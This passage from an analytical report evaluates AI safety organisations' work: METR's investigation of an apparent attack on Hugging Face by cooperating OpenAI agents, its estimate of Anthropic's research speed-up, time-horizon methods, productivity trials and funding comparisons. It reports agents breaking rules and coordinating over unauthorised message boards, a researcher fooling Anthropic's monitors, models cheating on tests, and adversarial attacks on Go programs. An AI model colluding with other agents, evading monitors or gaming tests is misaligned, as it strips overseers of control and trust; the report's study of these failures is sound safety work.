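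The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack. The Decoder reported that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. In this case, OpenAI had deactivated the main model and closed it even to its own researchers. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but could not explain how the behaviour arose in training, which was also out of scope.

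OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it in advance or check its claims. It is therefore hard to say how much the investigators influenced what OpenAI did next, though their effect on public knowledge is easier to see. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) treated the attack as a warning and reported researchers'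 view that better security alone would not prevent another. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September.

The attack also tests METR's earlier judgements, and the Frontier Risk Report holds up fairly well. It described agents that break rules to complete hard tasks but do not seek lasting power, which fits what happened at Hugging Face, although METR had not predicted cooperation on this scale. In June, METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. That reassurance looks less justified, because misbehaviour that is easy to see in a transcript still does damage if nobody reads the transcript in time. OpenAI has since said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards, and the attack in July lasted several days.

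### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe it had reached that threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement).

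Four METR researchers did the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the little-known website Bot Mutiny, reports that their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and that they held about fifteen staff interviews. If this is right, the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work. METR also saw internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

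METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

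The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in the work people want done.

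METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounted that Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said they were around twelve times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

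The 80% figure is the hardest part for anyone else to check, since it depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence might increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement, however, and Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who thought that the report was "missing too much".

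There is some reason to trust that judgement, because researchers are less likely to have gone looking for a result they did not expect. The result surprised METR's own team, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's estimate of the acceleration, though, added less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and one of 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR contributed more by giving an outside view of the causes and by concluding that nothing it had seen was likely to slow progress much over the next twelve months. METR said it was not confident in that conclusion, which it had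 revised several times during the assessment.

Cotra, who was not on the team, thought her colleagues' report showed that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

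## Methods, software and papers that others use

A test of one model matters less once a newer model replaces it, but methods and software can stay useful for years, and others can adopt them without asking their makers. METR's time horizon and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness are probably the four organisations' most widely adopted methods and software. Their adoption is easy to exaggerate because far more people cite such work than build on it.

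### How METR calculates a time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to compare across years because models soon get nearly everything right on a test, and a percentage on its harder replacement means something different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time humans take to complete a task as a common scale.

METR's researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A longer one is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and one of the longest is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster (8 hours). Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529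 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. How long the AI took did not matter. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. It has this form:

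log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The slope, β, sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 (an illustrative figure). An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the right-hand side is −1.4 and the predicted chance of success is about 20%. For a four-hour task, it is 33%. The chance reaches 80% for tasks of about half an hour, so the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

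The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, although people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the chance of success varies between two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

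The people who set the times also lacked the background knowledge that an employee has. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by an experienced colleague. The measure applies mainly to software. In a note on its limitations, METR (2026) said that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. It estimated that one Claude model's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

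### Who uses the time horizon

Newspapers and politicians mostly cite METR's time-horizon measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the power of computer chips. They also say the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. This may turn out to be the chart's largest effect, but it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that worried people in 2026.

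Developers, governments and forecasters also use METR's time horizons in their own analysis, which required nothing from METR beyond publishing its results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months for the trend and extended it to suggest that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take people weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use time horizons to estimate when AI will automate AI research, and METR says one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the forecasters' model.

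Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes figures taken directly from METR. This brings METR's results to Epoch's readers but does not independently check them, so the same trend appearing on both websites is only one piece of evidence.

Other researchers have analysed the data further. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a different model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that model, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on an eight-hour task only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% in the example above. Both models give a 50% success rate at two hours by construction, so the 50% horizon alone can't show which is right.

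Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The finding makes it harder to say what a given step along the exponential trend means, though they did not challenge the trend.

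People outside METR could find this only because METR made the data public. But it keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train on them.

### The shortage of very long tasks

METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol partly because it had too few hard tasks. Fitting a curve requires tasks that the model often fails, and the best models now fail few of METR's tasks.

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others.

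Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR's estimates for older models went down and those for recent ones went up. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR thought the new suite was better, but acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and was probably measuring something slightly different from before.

Within weeks, METR described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

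METR (2026) examined how much the results depended on its own choices, after finding a mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to about seven without the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

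In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon dropped to nine hours, even though the change improved its results, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and made it cross 50% at a longer task length. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave lower 50% horizons for recent models, though usually within METR's wide confidence intervals.

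Longer tasks would help most, but they are slow to make. Three timed attempts at each of twenty 200-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, nearly five times as much human work as the whole original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid this by predicting human times from models' performance instead of running a new study for each benchmark. That would be much cheaper, but it weakens the link to human work, which was the reason for using time as a scale.

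### What happened when programmers used AI

METR has also tested more directly how much AI helps people do their jobs, which a time horizon measured on tidy tasks does not show. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI tools.

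Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The sample was small and consisted of programmers who knew their code very well and used the tools of early 2025. The gap between how much the programmers believed AI helped them and its measured effect is probably the more lasting result, because companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR relied on this finding when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026.

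Much of the other attention was closer to citation than to use. METR lists coverage by Reuters, the *Economist* and eleven other outlets, along with a statistical replication by an economist. METR also ran its own follow-up, giving an AI agent a few of the programmers' tasks. The agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed review by a person. This helps explain how horizons could rise quickly while experienced programmers gained nothing, since METR scores most of its tasks automatically.

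The follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, was larger but less successful. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

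METR does not trust these figures. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the real benefit was larger than it measured. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it believes made recruitment harder. Higher pay might have produced better evidence, but it could not have solved the problem of timing people who run several AI agents at once.

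METR has since tried cheaper methods, such as a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April (METR, 2026). The typical respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a factor of three. This difference matters because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard of little value.

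METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too sceptical. METR weakly favoured the first explanation. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample is unlikely to represent technical workers in general.

Records of people's work are another possible source of evidence. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cut the time seven METR staff needed for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but treated this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the code was as good and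 as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.

These later estimates are more up to date, but they cannot replace the trial, which compared the same people with and without AI. METR has not found a way to do that well with newer tools.

### Responsible scaling policies

METR's early proposal that developers tie their safeguards to measured capabilities required no tasks or participants, and it may have had more influence than anything METR has measured. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Although ARC Evals, METR's name at the time, published its general case for these policies a week later, Anthropic's announcement credited it with originating the idea and leading its development. Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals for help with the tests of autonomous capabilities.

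OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. By February 2025, METR listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR was still advising companies on their policies in autumn 2025, and that December it updated its comparison of what the policies had in common.

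Governments then turned part of the idea into law. A California statute signed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a similar commitment for its signatories. These rules call for a kind of document that hardly existed before 2023, although METR did not write the rules and other people had argued for them.

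The commitments in the documents have been less secure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's original idea was that a developer would decide in advance when to stop, so this is a serious retreat by the first company to adopt it. The duty to describe and report risks remains, but the promise to stop is much less clear.

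It is hard to know what would have happened without METR. Anthropic's acknowledgement is good evidence that METR shaped the first policy, and later policies resembled it. Developers under political pressure in 2023 would probably have published some kind of safety plan without METR, but the plan might not have depended on measured capabilities.

### The Evaluation Harness and other shared software

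EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness addresses the problem that two people can run the same test on the same model and get different scores. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a researcher can ask the model for the letter of the answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each option. The score also depends on the wording of the question and the number of worked examples before it.

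Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) showed that a model's score can depend on the code used to run the test. Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored about 64% on MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, with the original test code, but about 49% with the version then in the Harness, which compared the full text of the options. Both versions were defensible ways to run the test, and the gap was larger than many differences between competing models. EleutherAI then changed the Harness to match the original.

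The Harness reduces this problem by fixing the questions, prompts, examples and scoring rule for each test in a shared file with a version number. It can run hundreds of tests on many kinds of model through the same interface. A researcher who reports the version and settings gives others a good chance of reproducing the result. The Harness cannot make a test meaningful. If a model saw the answers in training, everyone who runs that test on it will reproduce the same inflated score.

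Hugging Face ran its Open LLM Leaderboard on EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness from 2023 until it retired the leaderboard in 2025, and scored thousands of models. EleutherAI says that dozens of organisations use the software internally, including NVIDIA and Cohere. Most of these organisations are not frontier developers, whose internal tests are largely private. Academic papers that report Harness results are stronger evidence of use than citations alone, because producing those results requires running the software.

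METR built its own system for running evaluations, Vivaria, in 2023, and then replaced it with Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute develops and gives away. The change showed that the problem EleutherAI deals with, that results vary with the software used, also affects tests of agents. On the same tasks, o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR's confidence intervals included both figures for each model.

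METR, a nonprofit, released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, for use by others, including at least one government unit. It also published MALT, a dataset of cases where models behaved in ways that undermine a test, such as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute used MALT in its own research to check how reliably different monitors catch such behaviour.

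### A common format for results

Even when people run tests consistently, they store the results differently. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes scores scattered across leaderboards, papers, blog posts and software logs in incompatible formats. It offers a standard format for recording them and a public collection that anyone can add to. A record can include the model, the test and the settings, so readers can see whether two scores are comparable.

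The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that studies evaluations, launched the project in February 2026. According to the coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, its hosts are Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, so EleutherAI deserves only part of the credit for the standard.

Most of the evidence of adoption is still early. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a record to Hugging Face so that the score appears on the model's page. This could bring in many users, but Hugging Face is also one of the coalition's hosts. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, proposes using the coalition's format as the basis for storing results from its AI tests. Drupal is unconnected to the coalition, so its proposal is better evidence of outside interest, although it falls short of regular use. A US government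 body has reportedly adopted the format too, which would be stronger evidence, but it is unclear whether the body uses it routinely or has only tried it.

METR staff have contributed to two standards. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose about their evaluations, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Small groups tend to write such standards together, partly because the standards are useful only if many organisations follow them.

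### Pythia and Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI also trains models for other people to study. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) released language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version of it with duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version were given the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each model during training.

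This lets researchers study how a model changes as it learns, or how its size affects what it learns, with little else varying. A commercial model is much less useful for this because outsiders usually have only the finished version and do not know what text it learned from. In one of their own studies, Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training data had little effect on whether the model memorised it, so a developer couldn't protect sensitive text just by moving it to the beginning or the end.

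Researchers at frontier developers have also used Pythia. Nasr and colleagues (2023), a team that included Google DeepMind staff, extracted large amounts of memorised training text from open models including Pythia. Because the training data was public, they could check that the text came from it. They also attacked ChatGPT, but had to compare its output with a large collection of web text they had assembled. Pythia's models were never among the most capable and are now far behind, which limits what researchers can learn from them about advanced systems but matters less for questions about how training works.

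In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a team that included researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used a similar design to test a safeguard for open-weight models. Anyone can retrain these models, so teaching them to refuse dangerous questions offers little protection. The team tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the dangerous material.

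"Deep Ignorance" describes training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. A list of technical terms flagged documents, and in the fuller version of the filter a small AI classifier then decided which of these to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

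The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. They reported that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, however, so filtering would do little against a person who had the right documents and gave the model a search tool. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of what was missing.

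Developers were already filtering data before *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same week and said it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove some hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* added a public experiment with matched models that others can download and attack, which a developer is less likely to provide. The UK institute helped produce the work, so its involvement does not count as adoption. It is still unclear whether any developer changed its filters because of the results.

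### Beating superhuman Go programs

FAR.AI's work on the board game Go is a reason not to trust a defence just because it stops known attacks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

The attacking program beat KataGo without being good at Go, and amateurs could beat it. The researchers had it play KataGo many times and rewarded it for winning, and it found a weakness. In the most effective attack, it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked against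 other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded to the research by adding examples of these positions to the program's training, which is a clear documented use of the work. The new version dealt well with the original attack.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different type. The researchers trained a fresh attacker against each defence, and each attacker won most of its games. Many of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

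Go is an unusually favourable setting for building a defence, because the rules are fixed and the winner is always clear. Repeated failures to defend Go programs are therefore some evidence that language models will also be hard to defend, though the attacks themselves do not carry over. Researchers who work on language models often cite the Go results for this reason. Only developers of Go programs are known to have changed a product because of the results.

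## Output set against spending, and the costs that others bear

Public records rarely show both what these organisations spent and what they published in the same year. Where the two can be roughly matched, a paper or an evaluation seems to have cost the organisation between $100,000 and $1 million. The full cost was higher because developers, co-authors and volunteers did part of the work without charging for it.

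### What counts as an output

Comparing spending with output requires deciding what to count. A reasonable rule is to count a public piece of work once, in the year it came out, if it contains new findings or is something other people can use. Papers, evaluations of models, reviews of developers' risk reports, datasets and software qualify, but job advertisements, funding news and comments on draft regulations do not. Events and short research notes belong in separate columns, and joint work initially counts in full.

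An output total is easy to inflate unless different kinds of output have separate columns. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* lists 20 major releases and 14 "data insights" for the year. Adding them together would raise Epoch's output count by 70%, even though the amount of work is the same.

### Spending beside output

METR's recorded spending for 2024 was $8.2 million, but its list of updates is a poor guide to what it produced that year. The list has seven items for 2024, and none of them counts under the rule above. Three are comments on draft government documents, and four are notices about staff, funding and the previous year's work. The list omits RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024 and which compared AI agents with human experts on machine learning research problems. It also omits some of METR's largest projects of 2026, including the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging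 Face investigation.

METR's output is better documented for March to June 2026. Its progress report and list of updates for those months include seven items that fit the rule:

- the Frontier Risk Report
- the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol
- two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports
- a test of Anthropic's monitoring of its agents
- the Hawk platform
- MirrorCode, a benchmark made with Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code

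METR also mentions about six smaller notes and studies. Its spending for those months is not public, but at Redwood's 2024 cost per employee, 35 employees would have cost about $4.4 million over four months. That is roughly $630,000 for each of the seven outputs, or $340,000 each if the smaller ones are included.

The best year for comparing FAR.AI's spending with its output is 2023. Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, a summary of the charity's tax filing, gives expenses of $2.8 million for that year. Its figures need some caution, because it also says that 7713% of spending went on programs, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) counts 13 academic papers by December 2023. If all of them came out that year, they cost about $215,000 each. Some may be older, since FAR.AI began in July 2022, and that would raise the cost per paper. But the $2.8 million also paid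 for events that reached more than 160 machine learning experts and for a shared office with 40 members.

FAR.AI released 12 papers in 2024, according to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024). It also held two Alignment Workshops, and its Berkeley office hosted visitors for a total of more than 1,000 days. The Safe AI Forum, which FAR.AI fiscally sponsored, organised two meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. A fiscal sponsor usually reports a project's spending as its own, so dividing FAR.AI's 2024 expenses by 12 papers would probably count the cost of these meetings, one of which was in Venice, as spending on language model research.

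EleutherAI had an annual budget of under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). EleutherAI says its research has led to more than 200 papers since 2020, or about 30 a year. That works out to at most about $100,000 per paper, but the estimate is crude because it divides one year's budget by a long-run average and assumes that year was typical.

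Apollo is the hardest to assess. Judging by its staff numbers, it probably spent $2 million to $6 million in 2024. Dividing that between its two best-known outputs that year, its test of o1 and its December study of scheming, gives $1 million to $3 million each. This is too high, because Apollo did a lot of other work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* also describes its work on governance and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Apollo worked for particular clients too. In its account of its first year, it mentions looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before launch and advising a developer on the part of its scaling policy on deceptive models.

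| Organisation | Period | Spending | Main outputs | Spending per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $8.2 million, recorded | RE-Bench and other work; no full count | See the illustrative calculation below |
| METR | March–June 2026 | About $4.4 million, estimated from staff | 7, plus about 6 smaller ones | $340,000 to $630,000 |
| Apollo Research | 2024 | $2 million to $6 million, estimated from staff | Test of o1, study of scheming, other research and private work | Too incomplete to calculate |
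| FAR.AI | 2023 | $2.8 million, recorded | Up to 13 papers, plus events and a shared office | About $215,000 per paper, before removing the cost of events and the office |
| EleutherAI | 2024 | Under $3 million, reported | About 30 papers, from its long-run average | Up to $100,000 per paper |

EleutherAI and METR produce different kinds of work, so the table does not show that EleutherAI is several times as efficient. A METR evaluation can involve months of negotiation with a developer, confidential material and hundreds of hours of paid human work, while an EleutherAI paper may be a volunteer's analysis of an existing model. EleutherAI also relies more on people it does not pay.

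### What developers contribute

Free access to models probably doesn't appear in METR's recorded spending. Under the rules for Form 990, a charity leaves donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities out of its revenue and expenses. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for engineering as well as for evaluations and research, so the tokens replace some programming that METR would otherwise pay people to do. METR calls the amount "significant" but doesn't publish its value.

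The Hugging Face investigation is an exception because its three investigators disclosed using about $400,000 of free credits. They published four weeks after METR reached its agreement with OpenAI. If all three worked on nothing else during that time, their labour cost about $86,000 at Redwood's cost per employee. The credits would then be worth more than four times the labour, so counting only salaries would miss most of the project's cost.

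The credits' cost to OpenAI is less clear. The $400,000 is probably what an ordinary customer would have paid, and running the models may have cost OpenAI much less. The investigators might also have used fewer credits if METR had been paying. The $400,000 figure is right for someone repeating the investigation without OpenAI's help, but it overstates what OpenAI gave up.

Access is even harder to value because developers don't sell it. METR reports that one member of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, at a salary cost of perhaps $22,000. According to METR's progress report, the researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it could monitor a model's reasoning.

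Developers' staff also give their time, though this is probably a small part of the total. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the Hugging Face investigators. Even if each spent a full day on it, that would be less than two weeks of one person's work. The models that OpenAI trained for its 2025 study with Apollo were a larger contribution, but neither organisation has said what they cost.

### Volunteers, donated computing and low pay

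EleutherAI did some of its best-known work before it had paid staff. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* says its members wrote 28 papers, trained dozens of models and released ten codebases in the 18 months to early 2023. EleutherAI worked with the cloud company CoreWeave to train one of the models, GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model.

The Chronicle's figures allow a rough estimate of what that computing was worth. OpenAI spent $4.6 million training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At that rate, training a 20-billion-parameter model on as much text would have cost about $500,000, a sixth of EleutherAI's later annual budget.

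The value of the volunteers' time depends on how many there are and how many hours they work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported hundreds of volunteer researchers, while EleutherAI mentions 15 full- and part-time staff and "a dozen or so regular volunteers and external collaborators". Both could be right if most volunteers contribute only occasionally. If twelve people each gave ten hours a week for fifty weeks, their time would be worth $450,000 at $75 an hour. Another 300 people giving one hour a week would add $1.1 million. These illustrative figures suggest that volunteers could add 15% to 50% to a budget of $3 million.

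Paid staff may contribute too, by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the Chronicle that employees' pay tripled or quadrupled when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them away. If a researcher earns $100,000 but could earn $300,000 elsewhere, the organisation records only a third of what another employer would pay for the researcher's time. The difference may not be a cost to a researcher who prefers the job enough to think the lower salary fair.

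Comparisons with individual researchers can overstate an organisation's relative cost, because the organisation records costs that individuals often leave out. When someone objected that Apollo cost more per person than independent researchers, Apollo replied on the Manifund fundraising page *Apollo Research* that its budget also covered computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and an office. Independent researchers have some of these costs too, but they may pay them from their salaries or have a university pay them.

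### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that METR produced ten major outputs in 2024. Its recorded spending of $8.2 million would then come to $0.82 million per output. If developers and others also gave it tokens, access and time worth $4 million, a figure that is also assumed, the total cost would be $12.2 million, or $1.22 million per output, about 50% more.

Joint work changes the result further. If METR did four of the ten projects with an equal partner and took half the credit for each, it would have eight outputs instead of ten.

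| Method | Calculation | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded spending, full credit | $8.2 million ÷ 10 | $0.82 million |
| In-kind contributions added, full credit | $12.2 million ÷ 10 | $1.22 million |
| Recorded spending, credit shared | $8.2 million ÷ 8 | $1.03 million |
| In-kind contributions added, credit shared | $12.2 million ÷ 8 | $1.53 million |

The last figure is almost twice the first, although METR did the same work. If some of the $4 million was the partners' time on the joint projects, that time counts against METR twice, because it is added to METR's costs and the partners also get half the credit. If the partners' time was worth $1 million, the consistent figure is $11.2 million divided by eight, or $1.40 million.

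There is no agreed way to divide credit for a paper between institutions. If a paper had ten authors from four institutions, and three of the authors were at EleutherAI, EleutherAI could claim the whole paper, three-tenths of it (by authors) or a quarter (by institutions). If its average share were a third, its estimated 30 papers a year would shrink to about ten, and the cost of each would rise from $100,000 to $300,000. That is higher than FAR.AI's $215,000, although FAR.AI's figure would also rise if it shared credit with co-authors elsewhere.

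When several organisations claim the same work, their combined total is too high. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, gives researchers free use of its computing cluster. According to its *AISN #45*, the cluster supported 77 new papers in 2024 and has served about 350 researchers. It is fair for the nonprofit to count these papers, since many would have been too expensive to produce without the cluster. But if the researchers' own institutions also count them, a donor who adds up everyone's annual reports will get at least 154 papers instead of 77.

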